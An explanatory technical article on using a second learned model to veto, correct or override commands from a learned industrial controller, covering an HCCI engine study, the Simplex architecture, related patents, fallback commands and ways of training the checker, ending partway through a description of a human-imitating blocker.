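# Using a second learned model to veto or override an AI controller in industrial machinery

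## What a learned veto is and where it sits in a machine's controls

An industrial controller reads a machine's sensors and sets its actuators, the parts that move or meter something, such as injectors, valves, fans and compressors. Engineers have traditionally written the rule that turns readings into settings, but some controllers now learn it. They use a neural network or other statistical model that derives the rule from data or finds it by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results (reinforcement learning). A learned controller can handle machines too irregular for a hand-written formula, but it can also issue a damaging command in a situation its training didn't cover.

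One proposed safeguard is a second learned model, called the veto model, that sits between the first model (the primary controller) and the machine. Its developers train it separately on records of past operation, especially unsafe operation. They give it the authority to reject or change a command (the value or set of values sent to an actuator) before the command reaches the actuator.

### One command on its way to an injector

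Fuel injection is a convenient example because the command is small. In *Automated and Risk-Aware Engine Control Calibration Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2025), a study of a single-cylinder research engine, the command to the diesel injector is two numbers, the crank angle at which injection starts and the mass of fuel.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Engine Control* (Bedei, Koch and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete loop of this kind on a half-litre engine at RWTH Aachen University. The engine ran in homogeneous charge compression ignition (HCCI) mode, in which a mixture of air, fuel and leftover exhaust gas ignites by itself when the piston compresses it. HCCI is efficient and clean but hard to control, because no spark sets the moment of ignition and the hot gas left over from one combustion affects the next.

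The loop runs once per combustion cycle, which is every 80 milliseconds at 1,500 revolutions per minute. One sensor measures the pressure in the cylinder, and another measures an electrical current through the burning gas that carries information about its chemistry. The electronics use these signals to compute six values for the cycle that just ended, including the load, the heat released, the crank angle at which half the fuel had burned, and the steepest rise in pressure. Two more values give the target load for that cycle and for the next. These eight values make up the state, the description of the machine that the controller uses to make its decision.

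The primary controller, a small neural network on a Raspberry Pi, turns the state into a command that sets three durations: how long the intake and exhaust valves both stay shut, how long the gasoline injector stays open, and how long a second injector, for ethanol, stays open. The first duration determines how much exhaust gas remains in the cylinder. The command then goes to a separate control unit, where a safety monitor compares it with limits the team had set from earlier measurements on the same engine. The monitor passes a command within the limits unchanged and replaces any other with a permitted one. A fast circuit converts the result into electrical pulses for the valves and injectors, the mixture burns, and the sensors record what happened.

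All of this has to fit into about 13 milliseconds. The network usually delivers its command within 3, but a Raspberry Pi cannot guarantee its timing, so the team allowed 9 milliseconds, which is enough for more than 99.9% of cycles. When the command is late, the monitor is the last fallback because it runs on hardware with guaranteed timing. A checker in this position must therefore both judge the command and make sure the machine gets some command on time.

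The second job explains why the word "veto" needs some care. An office-holder who vetoes a bill leaves things as they were, but an engine that is turning cannot be left without an instruction. No fuel is also a command, and in an HCCI engine it means a missed combustion and less heat for the next one. Every rejection therefore needs a fallback command, which is whatever the machine receives in place of the rejected one. Three arrangements are common enough to need names:

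- In a **veto** in the narrow sense, the checker only accepts or rejects, and the fallback command is fixed beforehand (the last accepted value, say, or a safe idle setting).
- In an **override**, another source of commands takes charge. This may be the checker itself or a fallback controller, a simpler controller that the engineers already trust.
- In a **correction**, the checker alters the proposed command just enough to make it acceptable.

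If a proposed command lies too far from a known safe one, the Aachen monitor moves it back to the limit along the line between them. The monitor is a fairly simple learned model that interpolates between the nearest limits in its memory. Researchers call any such component a safety filter, whether or not it involves learning.

### Limits, interlocks and shutdown systems

Machines had protection long before they had learned controllers, and most of it stays in place when engineers add a veto model. The simplest kind is a hard limit on the command, which the controller cannot exceed whatever it computes. In another HCCI study, *Nonlinear Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Generative Uncertainty* (2026), the fuel injector must stay open for between 0.5 and 0.97 milliseconds, and the ethanol injector for at most 0.4 milliseconds.

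In *Control systems*, its guidance for plants with major hazards, Britain's Health and Safety Executive distinguishes the other devices by what they act on. An interlock prevents an operator or a control system from taking an action that might start a hazard. For instance, a burner interlock holds the fuel valve shut until a fan has blown the furnace clear of gas. A trip responds to the condition of the plant, and acts to bring it to a safe state when a measured quantity goes past a set point. Interlocks reset themselves once the condition clears, but trips should not unless someone has justified it.

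An alarm has no authority over the machine, so its value depends on a person noticing it, understanding it and acting in time. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action about one time in ten, and about one time in a hundred at best. Many industrial products called anomaly detection are alarms in this sense. The model inside may be identical to a veto model and differ only in what its output connects to. When an engine's combustions are 80 milliseconds apart, its operator cannot respond to an alarm before the next one occurs.

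The interlock is the most similar of these older devices to the learned veto, since both act on the command. A trip acts on a measurement of what the machine has already done. Suppose a command would put so much fuel into the Aachen engine that the pressure would climb faster than the team's limit of 5 bar per degree of crank rotation. A trip on measured pressure would respond only after the pressure had climbed, when the fuel was already burning, so it could stop the next cycle but not the current one. A veto on the command can prevent the first bad cycle, but it must predict what the machine would do from the state and the command.

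The veto model and the pressure trip can catch different faults. If an injector sticks open, the veto model doesn't detect the fault because the command was harmless, but the pressure trip responds regardless of the cause. If a pressure sensor drifts, a veto model that shares the sensor with the primary controller receives the same false reading, and both may go wrong together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it is why HSE asks for protective systems to be sufficiently independent of the control system.

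Nuclear power takes independence furthest. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2012), in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, report that Canadian regulations require a plant's safety systems to be completely separate from its control systems and, where there are two safety systems, isolated as far as possible from each other. The Darlington station has two safety systems, whose software runs to tens of thousands of lines, compared with hundreds of thousands for the control system. Wassyng and colleagues concede that lines of code are a crude measure, but the rough proportion is enough for their argument. They argue that the effort of verifying software grows exponentially with its size, so a small, separate shutdown system can be checked more thoroughly than a combined system could be. They add that the pressure to relax the rule comes from manufacturers, not regulators.

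A veto model in the command path, fed by the controller's own sensors, does not meet that description. It is better understood as an extra layer in front of the shutdown system that may reduce how often that system has to act. The textbook chapter *Safety* gives an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve keeps the pressure from getting that high. Better training of the primary controller corresponds to the thicker walls. The chapter recommends treating every learned model as an unreliable component and putting the protection outside it, and this applies equally to a learned veto.

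### Simplex: a trusted controller in reserve

The learned veto has a direct ancestor in software engineering. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute were working on a different problem, the fear of updating factory software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that improved a process on a pilot plant but never got the improvement into production. The technician who wrote the control programs had left, the last attempt to modify them had brought the process down, and the line manager did not want to try again.

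The Simplex architecture, developed by Sha and colleagues, lets new and possibly faulty control software run a machine while an older, trusted controller stands by. It sorts the machine's states into three classes. Operational states are those the job requires, mishap states involve damage or injury, and hazardous states lie between the two. The distance from the operational states to the nearest mishap is the safety margin, and the system must intervene before the new software has used it up. A privileged safety unit handles all communication between the new software and the outside, so it can cut that software off. Sha and colleagues demonstrated the idea on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps balancing it, and invited audiences to insert any bugs they liked. They report that control could improve but not get worse. The pendulum is a good test of the switching,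 but its physics fits in a few equations, so the result is weak evidence of how the design would perform in a factory.

The best-known form of the idea comes from Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation written under Sha, summarises it as switching between a high-assurance and a high-performance control subsystem. The difficulty is deciding when to switch. It is easy to check whether a program has sorted a list, but there is no such test for a control command, because nobody can say in general which command is correct. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* uses an easier test, which is whether the machine would still be within its stability margin after carrying out the command. The system rejects a command that might lead to instability and accepts any other, even though it may not be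 the correct one. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws developed for the Boeing 747, which have been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

*Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, describes a later variant for neural controllers and defines the classic rule precisely. The design has an advanced controller, a baseline controller that engineers have verified to be safe, and a decision module that switches between them. Let *f*(*s*, *a*) be the state that follows when the machine is in state *s* and receives command *a*, and let *β*(*s*) be the baseline controller's command in state *s*. The recoverable region *R* is the largest set of safe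 states that the machine never leaves under the baseline controller, so if *s* is in *R*, then *f*(*s*, *β*(*s*)) is also in *R*. The decision module must reject a command *a* whenever *f*(*s*, *a*) falls outside *R*.

Their example is a small vehicle whose baseline controller only brakes. At speed *v* and maximum deceleration *a*<sub>max</sub>, it needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*<sub>max</sub>) to stop, and the recoverable region is every state in which the nearest obstacle is farther away than that. At 4 metres per second, with a maximum deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 4 metres to stop, so it is still safe with an obstacle 5 metres ahead. But if the advanced controller commands it to hold its speed for another half-second, it will be 3 metres from the obstacle and unable to stop in time. The decision module therefore rejects that command while the vehicle can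 still stop safely.

Phan and colleagues list three ways to compute the switching rule. The first is to shrink the recoverable region by the farthest the machine could move in one time step, and switch as soon as the state leaves the smaller region. The second, for a machine that behaves deterministically, is to simulate the next step. The third is to compute every state reachable within the step and check whether any lies outside the recoverable region. In the traditional design, the baseline controller stays in charge permanently after the switch.

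### Why learn the rule at all

Each of the three methods requires a known recoverable region and a reasonably accurate model of how the machine moves. Both can be written in one line for a braking vehicle, but neither is available for an HCCI engine. *Stochastic Gradient Based Extreme Learning Machines For Online Learning* (2015) explains that HCCI has only a narrow region of stable operation, with misfire, ringing and knock among the instabilities to guard against. Bedei and colleagues state that the operating limits of their engine "are not known a priori" and must be found by experiment. They also judged the existing models of the process too inaccurate to build a controller on.

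Fixed limits do not fill the gap because they apply to each part of the command separately, and a combination of allowed values can still be harmful. An injection duration that is harmless with one valve setting may be too long with another, and the safe duration also depends on how the previous cycle burned, because some of its gas is left over. The Aachen team therefore sorted cycles into classes, partly by the timing of the previous combustion, and measured separate limits for each class. It is easier to have an algorithm fill in a table of such limits from the machine's logged states, commands and outcomes than to write it by hand, though an engineer could in principle do so, because the command has three parts, there are several classes of state, and the process varies at random from cycle to cycle.

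A learned veto replaces all or part of Simplex's decision rule with a trained model that estimates, from recorded operation, whether a command in a given state will lead to trouble. The rest of the design can stay the same, including the baseline controller as fallback, but the safety proof no longer holds. Simplex can guarantee safety, within its assumptions, because people have verified both the baseline controller and the rule for switching to it, whereas a trained model has an error rate. The case for learning is therefore strong only where the unsafe combinations of command and state are unknown. Where an engineer can write down the limit, the written limit is cheaper, faster and easier to check.

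### Missed hazards and false rejections

A veto model can make two kinds of error. It can let an unsafe command through, called a missed hazard, or block a safe one, called a false rejection. Reducing one tends to increase the other, because the model cannot fully distinguish safe commands from unsafe ones, so a stricter threshold blocks more of both.

The Aachen monitor's threshold is a single visible number. The monitor computes how far from the safe starting point a command may go, then adds a tolerance, which the team set by trial at 0.15 on a scale where 1 is the edge of the command's allowed range. Without the tolerance, the monitor would have blocked many harmless commands, because the team had set the measured limits conservatively, and the controller would have had less room to learn. But the tolerance also allows small violations. Bedei and colleagues found that it gave "a good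 compromise" for this engine. More data would make the limits more precise but wouldn't remove the trade-off, because combustion is partly random and the same command in the same measured state can turn out well in one cycle and badly in the next.

The harm each error does depends on what surrounds the veto model. A missed hazard may be tolerable in a slow process, where a trip will still act in time, but ruinous in an engine, where Bedei and colleagues warn that a single unsuitable command can do severe damage. A false rejection slightly reduces efficiency if the checker only makes a small adjustment to the command, but under the original Simplex rule, which switches only one way, a single false rejection permanently removes the advanced controller from control. Missed hazards are also easier to count than false rejections because they tend to leave a trace in the operating record. After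 a rejection, the machine carries out a different command, so the record doesn't show what the rejected one would have done.

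## How patents and published designs connect the second model

Companies have been filing patents on learned models that check AI controllers since at least 2008. A patent's claims are numbered sentences that define what the owner can stop others from doing. Its description may name machines and variations that the claims leave out. An examiner compares the claims with earlier publications and applies some other legal tests, but the applicant doesn't have to show how many accidents the invention prevents. Patents are therefore good evidence of how engineers would connect a veto model, but they provide almost no evidence of its effectiveness.

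### Siemens and the gas turbine

The patent closest to a learned veto on an industrial machine is Siemens's *Method for the computer-assisted exploration of states of a technical system* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2013), filed in September 2008 and granted in the US in July 2013. It addresses the problem that a learned controller needs data from many states of the machine, but collecting that data means trying commands whose results nobody knows. The claims cover any "technical system", but the preferred application in the description is a gas turbine, and the relevant quantities listed include the fuel supply, the valve settings and the humming of the turbine.

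The main claim combines a safety function with a backup policy. When a command would take the machine into a state it has never visited, the safety function first classifies the command as permissible or impermissible, and the machine executes it only if it is permissible. Once the machine reaches the new state, the backup policy takes over and returns it to states it has visited before, so it explores only one step at a time. The backup policy can be the turbine's existing controller or a learned one.

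The safety function learns from the lowest reward recorded after each pair of state and command, including while the backup policy was bringing the machine back. If this minimum is below a preset value, the command is classed as impermissible. For example, opening a fuel valve might raise the turbine's power at once but make the combustion chamber shake violently three steps later. The minimum reflects the shaking, which the immediate reward would miss. For an untried command, the safety function extrapolates from neighbouring records with a straight line or a quadratic curve. This is reasonable while the rewards change smoothly, but a flame can go out abruptly, and extrapolating from records just short of that point may not predict it.

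A later Siemens patent application, *Control Device For Controlling A Technical System* (Hein, Weber and colleagues, published in August 2022), names internal combustion engines as well as gas turbines. The sensor readings go to both the learned controller and a safety module, and the controller's output reaches the machine only through that module. The module passes an admissible command unchanged. It replaces an inadmissible one with either a default command for the current state or an admissible command calculated from the state and the controller's proposal. In the turbine example, the commands adjust the gas feed, the gas distribution or the air feed.

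Experts can supply the module's rules and limits, so it need not be a learned veto. One optional test does involve learning. The module may reject commands in any state that the training data cover thinly, and Hein and colleagues suggest estimating that coverage with a neural network. They also keep the module in place while the controller learns because, they say, a controller often performs poorly if it is restricted only after training. The performance signal passes back through the module, so the controller adapts to the module's changes. A European patent by Straehle and Geiger (2026) also builds the safe command into training, deriving it from a controller's potentially unsafe proposals.

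By April 2026, the US examiner had issued another non-final rejection of Siemens' *Control Device for Controlling a Technical System*. The examiner considered the check an abstract idea because a person could compare a command with a limit using pen and paper. The examiner also found the invention obvious, citing an earlier design by Kalabic in which a supervisor tries to solve an optimisation problem for the machine's current state. If a solution exists, the supervisor passes the command. Otherwise, the machine will very likely violate a constraint, so the supervisor changes the command and sets the penalty to its maximum. Although the rejection concerns ownership rather than engineering, it suggests that the basic arrangement was already familiar.

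### Hazard scores, twin networks and logical rules

Nvidia's patent *Detection of hazardous driving using machine learning* (Shirvani, Bramley and colleagues, 2021), granted in October 2021, is for road vehicles, although its description extends the idea to other computer systems. One neural network plans how to drive, and another, called SafetyNet, is trained on how not to drive and evaluates the plans. Its training examples can be real or simulated reckless driving, and another network trained to drive recklessly may help produce them. SafetyNet can output a single hazard score. An arbiter then determines whether to override the plan, and a hand-coded safety system can monitor the plans at the same time.

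SafetyNet produces a score, and a separate arbiter decides whether to act on it. Engineers could therefore change the score at which the arbiter intervenes, and with it the balance between missed hazards and false rejections, without retraining SafetyNet. Shirvani and colleagues also let the planner signal its intention to SafetyNet, so that SafetyNet does not misinterpret the plan. The same problem would arise on an engine, where a sudden cut in fuel could be a fault or the start of a planned shutdown.

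The claims cover networks trained on the same data and networks trained on different data. Lawyers draft claims broadly, so this doesn't show which works better. The choice matters a great deal for a veto model, because two networks trained on the same records are likely to have the same gaps.

Apex Artificial Intelligence Industries owns a family of patents on keeping neural networks within set conditions. *Self-correcting controller systems and methods of limiting the operation of neural networks* (Abeloe, 2019), granted in April 2019, claims a controller for an autonomous machine with a detector that compares the network's output with a fixed condition. If the output breaches the condition, an identical network that has been running alongside takes over, and the system retrains the original. In some of the claims, the system stores inputs and outputs only when the output has stayed within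 the condition, and retrains on those.

The design has two weaknesses. A twin with the same structure, training and inputs should produce the same bad output as the original network, so it helps when that network is damaged or hacked but not when the training has a gap. Retraining a network only on acceptable outputs also gives it no examples of its own mistakes.

Much of Apex Artificial Intelligence Industries' patent family is about cars, but *Controller systems and methods of limiting the operation of neural networks* also mentions the temperature of a refrigerator. Its detector can be a neural network trained to recognise the triggering event, which makes it a learned veto model. A related patent, *Apparatus and method for monitoring and controlling of a neural network*, granted in November 2023, claims a network that compares the outputs of two others. If their disagreement puts confidence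 below a set level, which one claim fixes at 60%, the controller stops at least one of them. The comparison can show that at least one network is wrong, but it can't show which one or detect a mistake that both make.

IBM filed a patent application for a different design, *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Logical Neural Network*, in November 2020. The network's neurons correspond to the logical connectives in written rules, such as "and" or "not". The network takes the current state and a proposed command, and calculates upper and lower bounds for the command's safety. It uses these bounds to measure how far the command contradicts the rules, and the system compares the result with a threshold before executing the command. An engineer could in principle trace a rejection to a particular rule, which is hard to do with an ordinary neural network. But someone must supply useful rules. The US examiner,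 who was still rejecting the application in 2026, pointed out that the worked example is about not revisiting a room, an action that is useless rather than unsafe.

### What the machine receives instead

The simplest fallback is to hold the last accepted command. This is safe when the process changes slowly compared with the interval between commands. An air damper in an office building, for example, can usually stay where it is safely for a few minutes. Holding the last command is dangerous for the fuel supply of an engine that drives a generator. If the electrical load suddenly disappears, the same amount of fuel will accelerate the engine towards a destructive speed. A checker is also most likely to reject commands during sudden changes, so the last accepted command may be out of date just when the machine needs a fallback.

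A fixed safe value avoids that problem, if one exists. For an ordinary gas heater, the safe value is no fuel, because the building will only cool down. For a fan that cools a hot machine, full speed is safer, because stopping the fan may destroy the machine. The right value may also depend on what has gone wrong. *Method and Safety Oriented Control Device* (2021), a US patent application, therefore proposes a learned model to determine or select the safe condition for an installation. This makes the fallback more flexible, but the choice of fallback can then be wrong for the same reasons as the original command.

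Sending the nearest permitted command, as the Aachen monitor does, preserves most of the intended effect of the primary controller's command. This suits a heating valve whose limit includes a generous margin, but it is a poor choice for a centrifugal compressor close to surge, a condition in which the flow reverses and shakes the machine. The nearest permitted command may leave the compressor at the boundary, where a small sensor error is enough to push it into surge. It would be safer to open the recycle valve wide, which sends gas back to the inlet.

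A fallback controller can keep responding as conditions change. Hans and colleagues would use the turbine's existing controller, which is sensible because it was built for that turbine. The danger is that a fallback controller takes over too late. An insulin pump, for example, cannot take back a dose, so once the learned controller has given too much, the fallback controller can only stop the pump and wait.

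Calling an operator works for a well-insulated cold store, whose temperature takes hours to drift, but it is useless as the only response on a fast-running engine. Even in the cold store, the compressor needs a command while the operator decides what to do, so calling the operator must always be combined with one of the other fallbacks.

### Switching back and learning from a rejection

In the original Simplex design, the trusted controller kept control after a switch. The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues adds a way back, and retrains the neural controller before it returns. It works as follows:

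1. The neural controller proposes a command, and the decision module checks it against the recoverable region.
2. If it would, the baseline controller takes over and the machine never carries out the rejected command.
3. The neural controller keeps proposing commands in "shadow mode", without any effect on the machine. A simulator calculates where each command would have led after one time step.
4. An adaptation module retrains the neural controller on these results. Any command that the decision module would reject earns a large penalty, and other commands earn a reward that depends on performance.
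5. The neural controller regains control when the machine passes a separate return test.

The test for returning control to the neural controller has to be stricter than the test for rejecting its commands, or control would pass back and forth at the boundary. One version simulates the neural controller for several steps and returns control only if none of them would trigger a rejection. Another returns control only when the machine is a minimum distance from the boundary. In a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the decision module rejects a full-speed command that would leave the nearest obstacle less than 0.41 metres away. That limit includes 0.2 metres for braking and a 0.2-metre safety gap, and the rest allows for blind spots between the sensors. Control returns only at 0.81 metres or more, and the extra 0.4 metres is the distance the rover covers in five time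 steps at full speed. A baseline controller that only braked might never reach that distance, so the rover's baseline controller stops, turns to a safe heading and drives on until the return test succeeds.

Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 random starting points, and the baseline controller took over in 456 runs. It was in control for about 71,000 time steps, each of which produced one retraining update. In tests of 1,000 runs with the neural controller alone, retraining reduced the number of runs with a command that the decision module would have rejected from 100 to 8, and increased the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. Three million more steps of ordinary training achieved less, probably because retraining concentrated on states the rover visited.

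They also tested two ways of handling rejected commands during training, using a simulated inverted pendulum. One replaced each rejected command with a safe one and trained the controller only on the replacement. The other kept the rejected command as a training example with a penalty. Controllers trained by replacement proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while those trained with penalties never did. Abeloe's design uses a different method of retraining, so this does not test it directly, but the result is still a good reason to keep rejected commands in the operating record along with the acceptable ones.

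Doing the same with a learned veto would be harder, because these experiments relied on a decision module that engineers had verified beforehand. Shadow mode also needs a simulator that can predict the next state, and the Aachen team did not trust any existing model of their engine to do this. A veto model could supply the penalties without a simulator, but each false rejection would then train the controller to avoid a good command, and hazards the veto model missed would go unpenalized.

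### Deadlines, sensors and the right to retrain

A correct veto is useless if it arrives after the command has reached the actuator, but some designs don't set a deadline. The US examiner observed that neither the claims nor the description of the Siemens application limits how long the check may take. *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning*, by Biondi, Nesti and colleagues, describes a watchdog, a timer that triggers a switch to the safe controller if the neural controller's output is late or missing. This covers only the neural controller, so a veto model would need its own watchdog.

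*The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind built for a real pendulum that needed a new command every 4 milliseconds. Over 10,000 samples, the round trip through the neural controller took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. The safety monitor calculated how close the pendulum was to instability in less than a thousandth of a millisecond, because it used only one short formula. In the slowest case, a second neural network that had to wait for the command would have had about 0.02 milliseconds left.

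Time pressure also led Nesti and colleagues to leave out a safeguard. In principle, the monitor should predict the state that a command will produce, since one bad command could take the pendulum beyond recovery. Their monitor checked only the current state. They report that this never caused a failure in their experiments, but their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and the same shortcut might fail on a machine with less margin. They also warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make a machine unstable. On their scale, where 0 is perfect balance and 1 is the edge of the estimated region, the safe controller takes over at 1 and hands back control only below 0.1.

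The designs also differ in how they assign sensors. The Siemens application sends the same state signal to the controller and the safety module, which exposes both to a common-cause failure. Biondi and colleagues connect cameras and other complex sensors only to the neural controller, and simpler sensors to both the controller and the safety-critical side. The monitor therefore doesn't depend on camera software, but a fault in the shared sensors could still affect both sides. Only the safety-critical side can operate the actuators.

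It is also unclear who should be allowed to retrain the veto model. The main claim of Apex's US patent 10,242,665, *Controller systems and methods of limiting the operation of neural networks*, prevents anyone from retraining it, and the condition the model enforces cannot change after installation. This protects the model from tampering and bad data, but it may slowly become wrong as machines wear and fuels vary. The Siemens safety function of 2008 learns from the machine's own rewards, so it could keep up with such changes, but anyone who can alter the rewards or the records can also change the safety limit.

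As a compromise, Biondi and colleagues suggest using a monitor network small enough to verify formally or test thoroughly, since detecting a faulty command may be much simpler than calculating a correct one. Engineers would have to repeat that work whenever they retrained the monitor. They would also have to test the monitor again whenever they retrained the primary controller, even if the monitor had not changed. Hein and colleagues propose training the controller through its checker. A controller trained this way learns to perform well using whatever commands the checker accepts. If the checker is a learned model, those can include unsafe commands it accepts by mistake.

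## How the second model learns to recognise an unsafe command

A veto model learns from examples, each of which needs a state, a command and a label for whether the command was unsafe. Most plants already log the states and commands. Labels are harder to get, because unsafe commands are rare in a well-run plant and a failure may appear seconds after the command that caused it.

### Where records of unsafe operation come from

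The most obvious source of training examples is the plant's own trips, because the log contains the readings and commands that led up to each one. But engineers normally put the set point short of damage, so a trip shows that the machine was heading towards damage, but not that it would have reached it. A broken sensor can also cause a trip. Someone has to remove these cases before training, or the model will learn to reject the harmless commands that came just before them.

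Near misses are more common than trips. For example, an engineer might count every time a bearing came within 5 degrees of its trip temperature as a near miss. A wider margin gives more examples, but it also teaches the veto model to reject commands that did no harm.

Ordinary logs can also mislead a model about cause and effect. If operators open a cooling valve whenever a reactor starts to overheat, the log will show open valves alongside high temperatures, and a model that learns only from correlations may treat opening the valve as dangerous. The log also lacks the unsafe commands that operators knew to avoid. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) avoided both problems by generating their training records with random commands, but they used a simulator, and nobody would send random commands to a running plant.

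A test bench lets engineers approach the limits on purpose, as the Aachen team did with its engine, but it tests one specimen in one state of wear, and few owners will pay to destroy it repeatedly. A simulated machine can fail any number of times for free, but only in ways that the simulator's equations cover. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) suggests using existing accident records and collecting failures wherever they do little harm, which might be in a simulator, with a person present or with the machine moving slowly. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) starts with a set of recorded violations, which people can stage under supervision before the primary controller begins to learn. These records only have to show ways the machine can go wrong, even if it never does its job well in them.

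Examples of failure become rarer as the primary controller improves, wherever they come from. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained a controller to play the video game Pong and made one area of the screen forbidden. About one observation in 166 involved a forbidden move during the first four hours, compared with about one in 100,000 once the controller had learned to avoid the area.

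*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) keeps unsafe examples in a separate store and draws a fixed share of every training batch from it. Otherwise, safe examples would crowd out the unsafe ones and the model would forget failures it had already learned. But if half of each batch is unsafe when the real proportion is one in 100,000, the model's output is much too high to read as a probability. Engineers then have to choose the threshold for rejecting a command using data with the real proportions.

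### Tracing a failure back to a command

Suppose a gas turbine receives one fuel command per second, and one of those commands causes its combustion chamber to start shaking three seconds later. If the engineers label only the last command before the shaking as unsafe, they label the wrong one. The last command may even have been a cut in fuel that came too late to prevent the shaking.

A simple remedy, used by Ju and colleagues, is to label a recorded state unsafe if a failure follows within a fixed window of steps, and safe otherwise. They give an unsafe label less weight the longer before the failure the state was recorded, because its connection to the failure is less certain. If the weight falls by a factor of 0.9 per step, a state ten steps before the failure counts about a third as much as one at the failure itself. They report that a long window helps the model catch slow failures,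 but makes it harder to train and sometimes too cautious.

The Siemens safety function for gas turbines instead labels each command with the lowest reward recorded after it. Both methods can label harmless commands as unsafe. If a harmless adjustment falls inside the window, it gets the same label as the harmful fuel command that followed it.

The command to label unsafe is the one that made the failure unavoidable. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, give the example of a car one metre from a wall and heading for it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the crash, so the unsafe command came earlier. That command is hard to find in a log, because the log records only what the driver did, not whether braking a second sooner would have prevented the crash.

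A person who vetoes commands as they come up avoids this problem, because each veto labels a specific command. But the person has to recognise the danger in time. Saunders and colleagues used only failures that a last-moment change of course could prevent. They point out that the decisive mistake in Pong may come hundreds of frames before the point is lost, and that a person would need to be skilled at the game to spot it.

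### Learning the unsafe or learning the familiar

A veto model can learn what unsafe commands look like and reject anything similar, or it can learn what normal operation looks like and reject everything else. The second approach is attractive in a plant with ten years of logs but only three serious incidents, because the model doesn't need examples of failures to learn from.

A model trained only on past failures will miss new kinds of failure, while one trained only on normal operation will reject safe commands that are missing from its records, such as the right response to the first very cold day. The model trained on normal operation also blocks improvements, because a learning controller is partly meant to find settings that nobody has tried. It also accepts anything that happened often, including previous operators' bad habits that slowly wore out the machine.

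*Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) describes a more careful version of the second approach. It starts with a density model, which estimates how common a combination of state *s* and command *a* is in the training records. The model's probability *P*(*s*, *a*) gives a rarity score, −log *P*(*s*, *a*), which is high for unusual combinations. The simplest filter rejects any command whose rarity score is above a limit. However, this filter can allow a familiar command that leads to a state from which every further command is unfamiliar, when it is too late for rejecting commands to help.

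Kang's Lyapunov density model corrects the score for what comes next. If *s*′ is the state that follows, the corrected score *G* satisfies

*G*(*s*, *a*) = max{−log *P*(*s*, *a*), min<sub>*a*′</sub> *G*(*s*′, *a*′)}

The second term is the score of the most familiar continuation from the next state. Suppose the limit is 4 and a command has a rarity score of 2, but the most familiar continuation scores 6. The corrected score is then 6, and the filter rejects the command even though its own rarity score is below the limit. Kang's simulated hopping robot fell over when the limit was too loose and stood still when it was too strict.

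This model learns from the same records as the controller it restricts, so, like the controller, it can be wrong about states missing from those records. Kang reports that the guarantee of staying near the training data still holds when the model has learned imperfectly, but weakens as its errors grow. Even a perfect model would guarantee only that the machine stays in states similar to those in the records, which helps if the records are of safe operation.

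### Classifiers and nearest neighbours

The most direct way to teach the second model to recognise unsafe commands is to train it as a classifier. Its inputs are numbers describing the state and the proposed command, and each training example is labelled 1 if unsafe and 0 if safe. After training, the model outputs a number between 0 and 1 for any new pair of state and command, and the system rejects the command if that number is above a threshold.

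A nearest-neighbour test can also recognise unsafe commands, without training a network. It stores the labelled examples and finds those closest to the new state and command. If most of these were unsafe, it rejects the command. Engineers must first put the inputs on comparable scales, or a difference of 50 degrees in temperature will outweigh a difference of 0.1 milliseconds in injection time. The Aachen monitor uses a similar method, interpolating between the nearest measured limits.

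Neither method explicitly predicts what the machine will do. Any advance warning comes from the labels, so a classifier trained with a three-second window can warn at most about three seconds ahead.

The number of possible situations is also a problem for both methods. The state of the Aachen engine has eight values and its command has three. If each of these eleven values were divided into just ten bands, there would be 100 billion combinations, and an engine running at 1,500 revolutions per minute would need more than 250 years to go through them at one per combustion cycle. Most combinations never occur, but the ones that matter for safety are among the rarer ones. A nearest-neighbour test at least gives a warning when the closest example is far away, but an ordinary classifier may return a confident 0.01 for a state unlike anything in its records.

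Another limitation is that a classifier labels a command as safe or unsafe but doesn't provide a better one. Dalal and colleagues note that this is manageable when there are only a few possible commands. If a fan has three speeds, the classifier can rule out the unsafe ones and the controller can choose from the rest. The limitation is harder to work around for a fuel mass, which can take any value in a range.

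Accuracy is a poor measure of such a model. If one command in 10,000 is unsafe, a model that accepts everything is right 99.99% of the time. The Aachen engine carries out 45,000 cycles an hour, so a model that blocked even 1% of safe commands would wrongly reject about 450 an hour.

### The blocker: imitating a person's vetoes

Saunders and colleagues trained a classifier on human judgement instead of on failures. They used reinforcement-learning controllers that played three Atari video games, and declared certain outcomes catastrophic. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it was dying on the first level. The procedure had three phases:

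1. A person watched the slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the controller proposed a catastrophic command, the person sent a safe one to the game and the controller received a penalty. The system stored every state and proposed command, and whether the person had blocked it.
2. The team trained a neural network, the blocker, to reproduce the person's decisions. Its inputs were the game image and the proposed command.
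3. The blocker took over from the person, and the game ran at full speed.

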